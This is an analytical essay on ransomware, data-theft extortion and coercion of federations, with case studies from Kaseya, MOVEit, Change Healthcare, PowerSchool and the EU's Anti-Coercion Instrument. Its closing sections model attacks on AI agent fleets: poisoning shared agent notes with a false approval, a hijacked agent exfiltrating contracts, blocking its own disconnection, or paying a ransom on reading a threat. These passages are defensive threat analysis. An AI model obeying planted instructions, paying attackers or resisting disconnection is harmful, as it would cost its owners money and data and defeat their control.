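The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* describes how the gang REvil worked. Its software left a note on the victim's computers linking to a website that showed the price and a cryptocurrency address for payment. The gang gave the decryption key to victims who paid. If a victim refused, they stayed locked out, and the gang typically published their stolen data or claimed to have sold it.

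A company with good backups can restore its files without the key, so the threat to leave them locked is much weaker. But backups don't stop attackers from publishing the data they have stolen. Many gangs now steal data without encrypting it.

Selling a key is a threat under Nozick's rule because the victim would prefer the course of events in which nobody had locked the files. It looks like an offer if the baseline is set after the files are locked.

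Attackers have more trouble meeting Schelling's condition that the victim must believe compliance will avert the harm. A victim can test a decryption key on a few files, but can't check that a gang has deleted stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* describes a similar lie by the gang Clop, which announced in June 2023 that it had deleted everything it had stolen from governments. Six weeks later, Clop listed the British and Irish communications regulators as victims.

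The decision to pay usually rests with executives, who take advice from lawyers, insurers and hired negotiators. They often have days to make it.

### How many victims pay

*The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of incidents end without a payment. In the previous quarter, when overall payment rates reached a record low, only 15% of Coveware's clients facing data theft alone had paid. Coveware, which published the report, helps extortion victims respond and negotiates for them. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so it benefits from the message that prepared companies needn't pay.

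GuidePoint, a security company that also negotiates for victims, had a similar result from a much smaller sample. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that just under 21% of GuidePoint's 29 clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, down from half of 18 clients a year earlier. The 21% is about six clients, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 38%. GuidePoint notes that its cases tend to be severe and that many of its clients have insurance.

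The payment rate in Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by a security software company, differs from these figures mostly because it covers different victims. It found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted had paid, but attackers encrypted data in only 56% of the attacks. If nobody else paid, the overall rate would be about 27%. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) relays similar rates of 28% from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and 31% from the telecoms company Verizon.

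Refusals to pay have cut the attackers' income without stopping the attacks. According to Chainalysis, ransom payments fell by 8% in 2025 to about $820 million, while the number of claimed attacks rose by about 50%. Income per claimed attack therefore fell by almost 40%. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026. When an attack costs little, a gang can make up for a low payment rate by attacking more victims.

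### Kaseya: one price for everyone

On July 2, 2021, attackers using REvil's ransomware exploited an unknown flaw in VSA, Kaseya's program for managing computers remotely. Most of Kaseya's customers were service firms that looked after other companies' computers. The attackers broke into about 60 direct customers and through them reached an estimated 800 to 1,500 businesses, according to The Record's *Kaseya obtains REvil decryptor, starts customer data recovery operations*. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close more than half of its stores, and the attack also hit 11 schools in New Zealand, according to CCDCOE's *Kaseya VSA ransomware attack (2021)*.

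VSA had permission to install software on all these businesses' computers, so the attackers could use it to install ransomware. The businesses' separate owners, offices and budgets did not prevent this.

In the Kaseya attack, REvil first demanded $5 million from larger companies and $500,000 from smaller ones. Two days later, according to CRN's *REvil Demands Record $70M In Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, it offered to publish a key that would unlock every victim's files for a single payment of $70 million. The Record explains that the gang couldn't negotiate with so many victims at once.

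If 800 to 1,500 businesses had split the $70 million, each would have paid between $47,000 and $88,000, far less than the separate demands. But the victims had no common body to collect the money, and each had a reason not to contribute, since a published key would also help those who had paid nothing. REvil's offer made payment a public good, so free-riding, which usually makes joint refusal difficult, became an obstacle to paying jointly.

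Kaseya was the obvious candidate to pay a ransom on behalf of all the victims, but it said it had neither negotiated nor paid, directly or through anyone else, according to PortSwigger's *We are confirming in no uncertain terms that Kaseya did not pay*. Some victims negotiated on their own. Infosec Institute's *REvil ransomware* reports that two victims paid, one of them $220,000, though others may have paid in secret. Most victims refused, probably because the attackers had stolen no data and had failed to delete the backups, according to SecurityWeek.

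About three weeks after the attack, Kaseya announced that it had a universal decryption key. The FBI had reportedly held the key for most of that time. In a letter to the FBI's director, the House Oversight Committee (2021) wrote that the delay may have cost victims, including schools and hospitals, millions of dollars. The FBI had wanted to disrupt REvil without alerting the gang, but REvil's websites went offline before the FBI could act. An FBI official later defended the delay to Congress as a long-term approach, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

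The key came too late to help some victims. MSSP Alert's *FBI Withheld REvil Ransomware Decryptor Key as Some MSPs Suffered Encryption* reports that the owner of JustTech, a service firm with about 120 affected clients, said the firm had already begun restoring all those clients' systems. Police in Poland arrested the Ukrainian Yaroslav Vasinskyi that October, and in 2024 a US court sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison for his part in REvil's attacks.

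The attack therefore did a lot of damage but seems to have earned the attackers little. Surviving backups are probably the main reason. Separate ownership also helped, because nobody could decide for all the victims whether to pay. A single company with 1,500 offices might have paid the $70 million if it expected to lose more by staying closed.

### Clop's mass thefts

Clop used a different method, which Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) traces through five campaigns. The gang obtains an unknown flaw in a product that many organisations use to move or store files. It steals data from as many of them as it can before anyone notices, then sends each a separate demand. It usually encrypts nothing, so backups don't help the victims.

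In late May 2023, Clop attacked users of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Emsisoft, a security company, had counted 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million affected people by June 2024. Cybersecurity Dive found that 84% of the known victims had not been using MOVEit themselves but lost data through another company. For example, a breach at the National Student Clearinghouse, which keeps records for American colleges, exposed data from 1,009 of them. Colorado State University did not use MOVEit directly, but six of its suppliers lost its data in the same campaign.

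Because the university had spread its data across several suppliers, the attackers had more ways to get it. Each supplier either used MOVEit or relied on another company that did, and the university could not have learned this from its own list of software.

The table shows Coveware's estimates for the five campaigns, except for the number of Oracle victims, which comes from Clop's own website. The last column is the number of victims multiplied by the share that paid.

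| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | 100 or more | about 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | about 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none among Coveware's cases | unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | more than 100 | among the lowest | unknown |

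Clop's victims in the MOVEit campaign were about a tenth as likely to pay as those in the Accellion campaign, but there were at least twenty times as many of them, so the number of payers probably rose. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), written while the MOVEit campaign was still under way, estimated that Clop might earn $75 million to $100 million from it. With 50 to 75 payers, that would be an average of $1 million to $2 million each.

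These figures are rough. Coveware wrote in 2023 that the money would come from "a small handful of victims", which doesn't fit well with 50 or more. Coveware also mainly sees the organisations that ask it for help, so it can't directly observe how many others paid or ignored the demand. But the estimates would have to be far too high for the campaign to have lost money. The flaw that Clop used in the Accellion campaign reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and if the MOVEit flaw cost about the same, one average payment would have covered it.

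The campaign against users of Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage their finances, staff and orders, is a better test of whether victims have become harder to coerce. Coveware considers the conditions close to ideal for the attackers, because the data was often sensitive and most victims could not work out what Clop had taken. Many victims would probably have paid in 2021, but in 2025 few even replied. Coveware does not estimate Clop's income from the campaign. *Ransomware Payments*, by Black Kite, which sells assessments of suppliers' security, similarly concludes that the extortion was less effective than before, even though the theft still worked.

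Coveware's explanation is that organisations have learned how little a payment achieves. Those that pay still have to notify regulators and the people affected, they may still face lawsuits, and the attackers may keep the data. Victims could learn this without acting together because the same lawyers and incident responders advise many of them. Each could refuse for its own reasons, so they did not need to organise a joint refusal.

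A supplier can also try to settle with an attacker for all its customers at once. In June 2026, a group called Icarus stole millions of sales records belonging to customers of the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid Icarus to delete them, but a second group then threatened the customers again, using samples of the data. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* (2026) reports that nobody has independently verified the payment, and that Icarus asked Klue to tell its customers not to pay the second group. A single payment on behalf of every customer can't end the threat if several criminals have copies of the data.

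### Change Healthcare: a sector with one hub

Change Healthcare, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year when a gang called ALPHV encrypted its systems in February 2024. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the attackers had used stolen login details on a portal that did not require a second form of identification.

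Across the country, pharmacies couldn't check patients' insurance and hospitals couldn't submit claims. The American Hospital Association, a trade group, surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported direct effects on patient care. These hospitals had separate owners and computer systems, and most had no part in the security failure. But they depended on one company to get paid, and only that company could decide how to answer the attackers.

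Witty testified that he decided to pay the ransom, which was $22 million in bitcoin. ALPHV then disappeared with the money, apparently without sharing it with the partner who had carried out the attack. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to have the same data, published samples and demanded another payment. The US health department's tally of people affected eventually reached about 193 million.

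UnitedHealth said the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, so the ransom was less than 1% of that. This shows how much pressure an attacker can put on a hub. Even a 1% chance of avoiding a loss that size would have been worth more than the ransom. Many services still stayed down for weeks after the payment.

Coveware estimates that Clop made three to five times as much from thousands of MOVEit victims as ALPHV made from one hub, Change Healthcare. But the attack on the hub disrupted a whole sector at once, which the MOVEit thefts did not do.

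### Maersk: copies that fell together

In June 2017, an attack called NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk, which had offices and port terminals all over the world. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but it was a wiper, a program that destroys data, and paying would not have brought the files back. In Schelling's terms, it was brute force disguised as coercion. Western governments have attributed it to the Russian military, which was attacking Ukraine. It spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, reached tens of thousands of companies and cost some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), from the American think tank FDD.

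In a 2018 Wired article, the journalist Andy Greenberg reconstructed what happened inside Maersk. The company had about 150 domain controllers, servers that hold a map of the network and control who can log in. Each regularly copied its data to the others, so any one could replace any other. Maersk therefore kept no separate backup. NotPetya quickly wiped every domain controller that was online.

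One controller in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. The connection was too slow to send its data to the recovery team in England, so staff flew a hard drive there, with a handover in Nigeria. Maersk's chairman later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

Maersk's 150 synchronised copies protected it very well against a broken disk or a fire in one office, but hardly at all against an attack that could reach every copy. Geer and colleagues had drawn this distinction in 2003. The copy in Ghana survived only because it was offline, since its design was no better than the others', and a company can keep a copy offline on purpose.

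### How attackers choose and how victims affect one another

Coveware's 2023 analysis describes the attackers' choice as a trade-off between effort and expected income, which is the chance of payment multiplied by the likely sum. A dentist without backups will probably pay but can't afford much. A large company can afford a lot, but the attackers may need weeks of skilled work to do enough damage. Gangs that automatically attack many small storage devices tend to set a low, fixed price because negotiators would cost too much. Attacks that take less effort may be changing this trade-off, and Hinton reports that GuidePoint wants companies to revisit risk estimates that depend on how much effort an attack takes.

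One organisation's precautions also affect the others. In *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017), Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags built what they believe is the first game-theoretic model of the ransomware economy. In the model, organisations in different industries decide how much to invest in backups and whether to pay if attacked, and an attacker responds to those choices. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) credits them with showing that coordinated investment in backups can deter attackers.

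Suppose it costs a gang $10,000 to attack a firm, and only firms without backups pay its $100,000 ransom. If 30 of an industry's 100 firms lack backups, the gang makes an average profit of $20,000 per attack. If only five lack backups, it loses an average of $5,000 per attack and has reason to leave the industry alone. But a firm that starts making backups lowers the gang's average income per attack by just $1,000, and the other 99 firms get most of the benefit of that. Each firm will therefore tend to invest less in backups than would be best for the industry as a whole.

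Shared software creates another dependence, because a user who doesn't install security updates can help an attack spread. *Economics of Ransomware Attacks* (August, Dao and Niculescu, 2019 working paper; revised version published in *Management Science*, 2022) models how large-scale ransomware affects software companies and their customers. In the model, a higher ransom, or a gang less likely to keep its word, can increase both the number of people who use the software and the seller's profit. The reason may be that users take more care to install updates when they can't count on recovering by paying a small ransom, which makes the software safer for everyone.

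In both models, making payment less attractive can help others besides the victim who refuses to pay. The models also assume that organisations weigh costs and risks fairly well. Coveware's experience suggests that first-time victims often don't, because fear of loss makes them underestimate how badly things can go after they pay.

### From companies to AI instances

An orchestrator that can change other agents' instructions can be as dangerous as Kaseya's VSA. Using several suppliers may not remove the danger. A company could buy agents from six firms and later discover, as Colorado State University did with MOVEit, that all six rely on the same product. To know how independent its agents are, the company would have to ask each supplier which model, hosting service and tools it uses.

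A company has little reason to pay an attacker to repair a corrupted purchasing agent if it has a copy of the agent's notes and instructions from before the attack. If the agents constantly synchronise their notes, a false approval planted in one set will reach the rest, just as NotPetya reached all of Maersk's connected domain controllers. A daily copy that no agent can alter would limit the loss to about a day's notes. The company would still have to block the original attack before restarting the agent, since the new instance would have the same weakness.

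Restoring an instance can't undo what it has already done. The supplier keeps any money that the agent sent, and an attacker who has copied confidential contracts can still threaten to publish them. Letting each agent read only its own suppliers' contracts limits what an attacker can copy. If all the agents can search a shared archive, an attacker who compromises one of them could copy every supplier's contracts, much as the breach at the National Student Clearinghouse exposed records from many schools at once.

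The change in victims' behaviour may not carry over either. The share of Clop's victims who paid fell from roughly a quarter to almost none over about five years, as lawyers and responders passed on what they had learned. A single update could change every copy of a model much faster, for better or worse. REvil had too few negotiators to bargain with 1,500 businesses, but an attacker using AI negotiators might not have that problem and could tailor a demand to each victim.

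Unlike an encrypted server, an AI agent may also be able to pay the ransom itself. A gang that encrypts a server has to convince people to pay, and they can take days to decide and ask for advice. A purchasing agent with its own budget can pay within seconds of reading a threat. The company can restore the delay by requiring agents to pass every threat to a person and having its payment software block payments to the sender until that person replies.

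## Federations under blackmail

Because a company owns all its agents, it can order them to pass every threat to one person. A federation, a body whose members decide some matters alone and some together, has less control over its members. A coercer can press the centre, the weakest member, or both in turn. The members who can give in are not always the ones a refusal would hurt.

### PowerSchool: a payment that did not protect the members

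School districts that store their records with the same supplier are a very loose federation, with the supplier at the centre. PowerSchool runs the most widely used student information system in American schools, according to *PowerSchool Paid a Hacker's Ransom. Now Cyber Criminals Are Threatening Schools* (Langreo and Prothero, 2025). In December 2024, an attacker stole the personal data of millions of students and educators from PowerSchool. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the data included contact information, medical notes and some Social Security numbers.

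The attacker threatened PowerSchool, and PowerSchool alone decided to pay, although the data described other organisations' pupils and staff. The company later said it had believed paying was in the victims' best interest, according to CPO Magazine. WPR reports that one Wisconsin district told families they didn't need to do anything and that PowerSchool had received "reasonable assurances" from the attacker that no copies of the data remained.

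Five months after the payment, someone sent new demands to four of the districts, according to CyberScoop's *PowerSchool customers hit by downstream extortion threats*. The sender may or may not have been the original attacker, but samples of the data matched what the attacker had stolen in December. Employees of a Toronto school board and North Carolina's education department were among those who received demands, according to IT Brew (2025).

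As in the earlier data thefts, the payment had bought only a promise, and it did not protect the districts. They also bore much of the burden of the breach. The Center for Internet Security's *Critical Support for Navigating the PowerSchool Breach* reports that at least one Pennsylvania district shut down its whole network and that others went back to keeping records by hand.

The payment may still have achieved something, since the attacker might otherwise have published everything in January, and only four districts are known to have received demands. But those demands reduce how much such a promise is worth. Suppose publication would do $10 million of damage, and paying lowers its chance from 80% to 60%. The payment is then worth at most $2 million, even though the threat is of $10 million in damage. If the attacker can also collect from the members afterwards, the centre's payment is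 only part of what the federation could end up paying.

Once the demands reached the members, each had to decide how to respond. The Government of the Northwest Territories in Canada knew of no local clients who had received one, but it still told anyone asked for a ransom not to reply and to forward the message to the national cyber centre. Such advice helps coordinate refusals, but it doesn't stop a frightened member from paying.

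### Laws that forbid members to pay

Some governments have gone further and taken the decision away from their members. The table compares two American laws with the British government's plan.

| Place | Who may not pay | What the rule forbids | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | State agencies and local government, including school districts | Paying, or even communicating with, an attacker who encrypts data and demands a ransom | Passed in 2021 |
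| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Paying or otherwise complying with a ransom demand | Passed in 2022 |
| United Kingdom | All public bodies and the operators of regulated critical infrastructure | Paying a ransom | Still a proposal in February 2026 |

These bans work as commitments because a town clerk who can't legally pay has nothing to offer an attacker, and the legislature can't change the law in the few days a ransom demand usually allows. North Carolina's ban on communicating with attackers also makes its officials unavailable, which was one of Schelling's protections against extortion. But that law covers attackers who encrypt data and offer to unlock it, so it doesn't clearly apply to demands over stolen data like those in the PowerSchool case.

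Taylor Wessing explains that the British plan would extend an existing ban on payments by government departments. The government confirmed in July 2025 that it would go ahead, according to Leiu's *UK government moves to ban ransomware payments for public sector* (2025). Goodwin's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* (2026) describes the ban as one of three proposed measures. Private companies outside the ban could still pay, but they would have to notify the government first. The government could then offer advice and support, according to Horton's *Ransomware* (2025).

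Nearly three quarters of respondents to the British consultation supported the ban, but their support isn't evidence that it would work. Mondaq notes that the assumption that a ban makes public bodies less attractive targets "remains untested". Ransomware attacks have increased in general, so a rise after the American laws took effect doesn't show that they failed. A useful test would compare similar organisations that are and aren't covered by a ban over the same period, and count attempted attacks as well as payments.

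The earlier example of a $200,000 campaign against 100 organisations shows why a partial ban may disappoint. Without a ban, five organisations pay $100,000 each, and the attacker makes a profit of $300,000. Suppose a ban covers 40 of the organisations, including two of those five. An attacker who can't tell which are covered still collects $300,000 from the other three and makes a profit of $100,000, so the campaign continues and the 40 still suffer the damage. An attacker who can tell drops the 40, saves perhaps $80,000 in costs and makes a profit of $180,000. The ban then protects the organisations it covers, but attackers have more time for the others. Slaughter and May raises this concern about Britain's private companies.

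Critics also object that a ban punishes the victim. A hospital that can't restore its systems may face weeks of disruption that a payment would have shortened, while its refusal mostly benefits other hospitals that attackers might have targeted later. Mondaq makes a similar point about essential services. The objection is strongest when the government imposing the ban leaves the victim to pay for recovery. A government could answer much of it by funding backups beforehand and emergency help afterwards, but Slaughter and May asks how Britain would fund its new rules. Letting ministers grant exemptions would help in the worst cases but would also give attackers a reason to cause enough damage for the victim to qualify.

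### Allies with different hostage policies

A government's laws can't stop its allies from paying kidnappers. According to Boston University's *POV*, the American and British governments say they don't negotiate with terrorists, while France and Spain have implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments. When a group seizes hostages from several countries, each government decides whether to pay for its own citizens. Refusing may lead to a hostage's death, but the money from a payment can fund the kidnapping of someone from another country.

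Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, measured how concessions affect later kidnappings. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that detects when the rate of kidnapping changed. In 2001–2013, terrorists' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over 1978–2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

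These figures support the view that paying encourages more kidnapping, but they come from historical records, not an experiment. Countries that make concessions may differ in other ways, such as how many of their citizens work in dangerous places. Governments also have reasons to hide payments, so researchers may overestimate how often some countries refuse to pay.

Refusing to pay ransoms does not keep a country's citizens safe either. Americans were the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped between 2001 and the study's publication. Sandler argued that the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid, which is plausible but impossible to observe directly.

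Some kidnappers don't mainly want money. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that the Islamic State, which earned about $3 million a day from oil, valued killing the American journalist James Foley in a propaganda video more than collecting a ransom for him. Kidnappers in Algeria beheaded the French hiker Hervé Gourdel, although many people believed France paid ransoms. A policy of refusing to pay can't deter a group that gains more from a killing than from a payment.

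Allies also weaken each other's ransom policies when those policies differ. *How Much are Americans Worth?* (International Affairs Review, 2015) cites Brandt and Sandler's view that the American policy of refusing ransom is futile because other governments pay. Kidnappers who seize foreigners without knowing their nationality need only a few from countries that pay in order to profit. People from other countries are then captured too, even though nobody will ransom them.

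A binding joint refusal would remove this problem, at least when the kidnappers want money. From 2014, the United Nations Security Council called on states to keep ransom money away from terrorist groups, but its resolutions didn't explicitly ban the payments, and some states kept paying. Each government still had to choose between a common policy and the life of one of its citizens.

### Lithuania: a member that could concede but not retaliate

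In November 2021, Taiwan opened an office in Lithuania's capital with "Taiwanese" in its name, where most countries allow only "Taipei". China treated the name as a step towards recognising Taiwan as a state. It blocked Lithuanian goods at customs and pressed companies in other countries to stop using Lithuanian parts. Lithuania's exporters bore most of the cost, but the pressure on foreign companies gave businesses elsewhere in the EU a reason to want Lithuania to back down.

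Lithuania could have ended the dispute by changing the name, but it could not impose tariffs on China alone, because EU members have handed trade policy to the Union. A member in this position can give in on its own but needs the others' help to retaliate. Lithuania's government kept the name, although its president called it a mistake in January 2022. That month the EU brought a case against China at the World Trade Organization. It suspended the case two years later and then let it lapse.

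The European Commission, the EU's executive, had announced plans for a stronger tool before the dispute began, and it proposed one in December 2021. The resulting Anti-Coercion Instrument took effect on 27 December 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as applying or threatening measures that affect trade or investment in order to make the Union or a member adopt, change or abandon a particular act. Unlike Nozick's definition, this one does not require the target to give in.

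The procedure has several steps:

- The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
- If it finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the members' governments vote, to confirm this. The Council should decide within eight weeks, and normally within ten at most.
- The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and offers talks.
- If that fails, the Commission can impose trade or investment restrictions, but not if the committee of member states that reviews its plan fails to reach an opinion.

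A response to actual coercion normally starts up to three months after it is adopted, which gives the coercer time to back down. If the coercer has only made a threat, the response starts when the coercer carries it out. This comes close to Schelling's idea of a commitment, because the coercer can know in advance what response it will face if it acts on the threat.

### One member to break, or many

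To confirm coercion, the Council needs a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But most foreign policy decisions require unanimity. To block one of these, a coercer needs to sway only one government, perhaps by threatening its exports or promising it an investment.

To block a decision by qualified majority, the coercer needs 13 of the 27 members, or at least four that together have more than 35% of the population. If the coercer has an independent 5% chance of winning over each government, the chance of getting at least one is about 75%. The chance of getting four or more is about 4%, and most groups of four would have too little of the population to block a decision.

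As with payment approvals, unanimity has the opposite effect when the coercer wants the federation to act, because one member that holds firm can block a concession. A veto therefore protects the federation if deadlock means refusing the demand, but helps the coercer if deadlock leaves the federation unable to respond.

In September 2026, eleven EU members, including France and Germany, asked for wider use of qualified majorities in foreign policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They argued that a culture of consensus should not prevent common action. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* defends a government's right to refuse a common position it considers contrary to a vital interest. This objection is serious because majority voting can expose a threatened member as well as protect it. Members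 that face no threat might vote for retaliation whose consequences the threatened member would bear, or vote to abandon it.

A majority may also be hard to assemble when a threat affects only a few members. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* lists 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest case affected seven members, fewer than half of the 15 needed, and 12 members don't appear in the list. In every case, the targeted members needed support from governments that had less to lose from the coercion and might face retaliation for helping.

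The Observatory proposes letting the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred, while members keep control over countermeasures. At present, governments that fear retaliation can block the finding, even though it does not itself harm anyone. Under the proposal, members would lose this early chance to block a response, but a coercer could still pressure them before they decide on countermeasures. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) similarly concludes that the main obstacle is getting members to agree to use the instrument. Schaupp also wrote the Observatory's paper, so the two works aren't independent.

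### Greenland: threatening some members to isolate one

On 17 January 2026, US President Donald Trump threatened eight European countries with an extra 10% tariff from 1 February, rising to 25% by June. The tariff would stay until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland, a semi-autonomous territory of Denmark (Euronews, 2026). The eight countries (Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom) had sent small military contingents to the island or planned to.

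Only Denmark and Greenland could have agreed to what Trump demanded, but a refusal would have hurt exporters in all eight countries. The threat therefore gave the other seven a reason to press Denmark or withdraw their support. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) describes it as an attempt to divide the EU. Six of the eight were EU members, far fewer than the 15 whose votes were needed to confirm coercion. The other 21 members faced no new tariff, but Bruegel warned that the United States might extend the tariffs to all of them if the EU retaliated.

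The Anti-Coercion Instrument was also slow compared with the threat. Trump gave 15 days' notice, while the Commission's examination alone can take four months. Governments could have moved faster, since the time limits are maximums, but they tried diplomacy first, according to Newswav's *EU holds back trade 'bazooka' as it seeks diplomatic solution*. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted to activate the instrument (Brezar, 2026, *Trump suspends European tariffs after 'framework' Greenland deal agreed*).

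The EU had an older set of countermeasures that was potentially more useful. In 2025, it had adopted tariffs on €95 billion of American goods, then suspended them as part of a trade deal. According to Bruegel, the suspension would expire on 7 February unless the Commission proposed to extend it. The tariffs would therefore take effect if the EU did nothing, whereas the Anti-Coercion Instrument required it to act. A federation whose members struggle to agree can make a threat more credible by arranging in advance for the response to start automatically.

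On 21 January, Trump dropped the tariff threat after talks with NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, and announced the framework of a future deal on Greenland. EU leaders met the next day but failed to agree on activating the instrument, according to Radio Moldova's *European leaders split over retaliatory tariffs following Trump's Greenland pivot* (2026). The Journal reported that the EU's approval of the trade deal would go ahead after all.

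According to DW (2026), Macron credited the united European response for Trump's reversal, which came only hours after the EU moved to suspend approval of its trade deal with the United States. That timing gives his view some support, but the threat had also set off a mass sell-off in financial markets the day before the reversal (Fortune, 2026). Trump himself pointed to his talks with Rutte, and *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland* (Cook, 2026) reports that he backed down after NATO agreed to boost security in the Arctic. Because all of this happened within days, nobody can say with confidence how much of the reversal was due to European unity.

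Denmark didn't give up Greenland, so the threat failed in its stated aim, but it was still partly rewarded if it helped bring about the new NATO commitments. Threats against selected members also continued. In June, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. A country could escape that threat by dropping its own plans, without waiting for the others.

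### Compensating the member under threat

A federation can make it easier for a member to hold out by sharing the cost of refusal. Suppose a coercer threatens one of ten members with €100 million in lost exports unless it drops a policy. Dropping the policy would cost that member €60 million. It would also cost each of the other nine €10 million, because the coercer would use the same method on them later. The threatened member would lose less by giving in, but the ten together would lose €150 million if it gave in and only €100 million if it refused.

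If each of the other nine contributes €5 million, the threatened member's loss from refusing falls to €55 million. That member now does better by refusing, and each of the others saves €5 million. But each of the nine would prefer the other eight to pay, so the members need a binding agreement before the threat arrives. If the coercer knows about the agreement, it may see no point in making the threat.

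The EU's arrangements don't yet provide this. If the EU obtains compensation from a coercer, the 2023 regulation allows it to consider passing the money on to the companies that suffered. That money would come late, if it came at all, so a government deciding whether to hold out could hardly count on it. In April 2022, the Commission approved a €130 million Lithuanian scheme to support affected companies, but the other members did not share the cost.

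The Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism for members facing coercion or trade retaliation and plans to present it in December 2026. Chen (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU is reportedly developing 'solidarity instrument' amid trade differences with China* that the mechanism would need funding while members are already arguing over the EU's next long-term budget. If the fund needed a new agreement for every case, the coercer would have another decision to obstruct.

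Money can also reduce a member's dependence on the coercer before any loss occurs. In September 2026, the EU offered Greenland €200 million over two years for projects such as hydropower and internet connections. Cook reports that the Commission also wants to double its budget support to around €500 million from 2028. This funding makes an outside offer of investment less tempting, though it isn't compensation for a tariff.

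A member that expects the others to compensate it for its losses may take less care to avoid disputes, or may exaggerate the damage. Covering only part of the loss, as in the example, leaves the member some reason to be careful. Hospitals under a payment ban and PowerSchool's customers have a similar need for support, since they too may suffer for a decision someone else made.

### Why AI instances are not member states

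Member states have their own voters, industries and budgets, so a policy that is best for the federation can still be worse for one of them. Twenty purchasing agents with one owner have no separate interests unless their instructions create them. So the owner doesn't need to compensate an agent for refusing a threat, and a rule against paying doesn't sacrifice one agent for the others. The objection that payment bans punish victims still applies to people who depend on the system, such as workers at a factory that runs out of parts.

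The owner can also choose voting rules for security alone. A veto in the EU protects a government's right to pursue its own interests, but an agent's veto is only a safeguard, so the owner can grant it for some decisions and withhold it for others. The company could require unanimous approval to change a supplier's bank account, because failing to agree leaves the old account in place. It should not require unanimity to disconnect an agent that may be under an attacker's control, since that agent could then block the decision. Payment software could instead suspend the agent automatically once two others raise an alarm.

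Copies of one model are also more likely than governments to give in together. The 75% and 4% figures apply to members that decide independently, so a company shouldn't expect the same benefit from replacing a veto with a majority vote among copies.

The comparison works better for agents with different owners. If six companies' agents share a delivery network and an attacker threatens to disrupt one company's shipments unless it reveals the others' prices, that company may gain by giving in. Telling its agent to be loyal to the group wouldn't help much, because the company can change the instruction. Before the attacker chose which of them to threaten, the six owners would need to sign a contract that forbids the disclosure and splits the losses from refusing.
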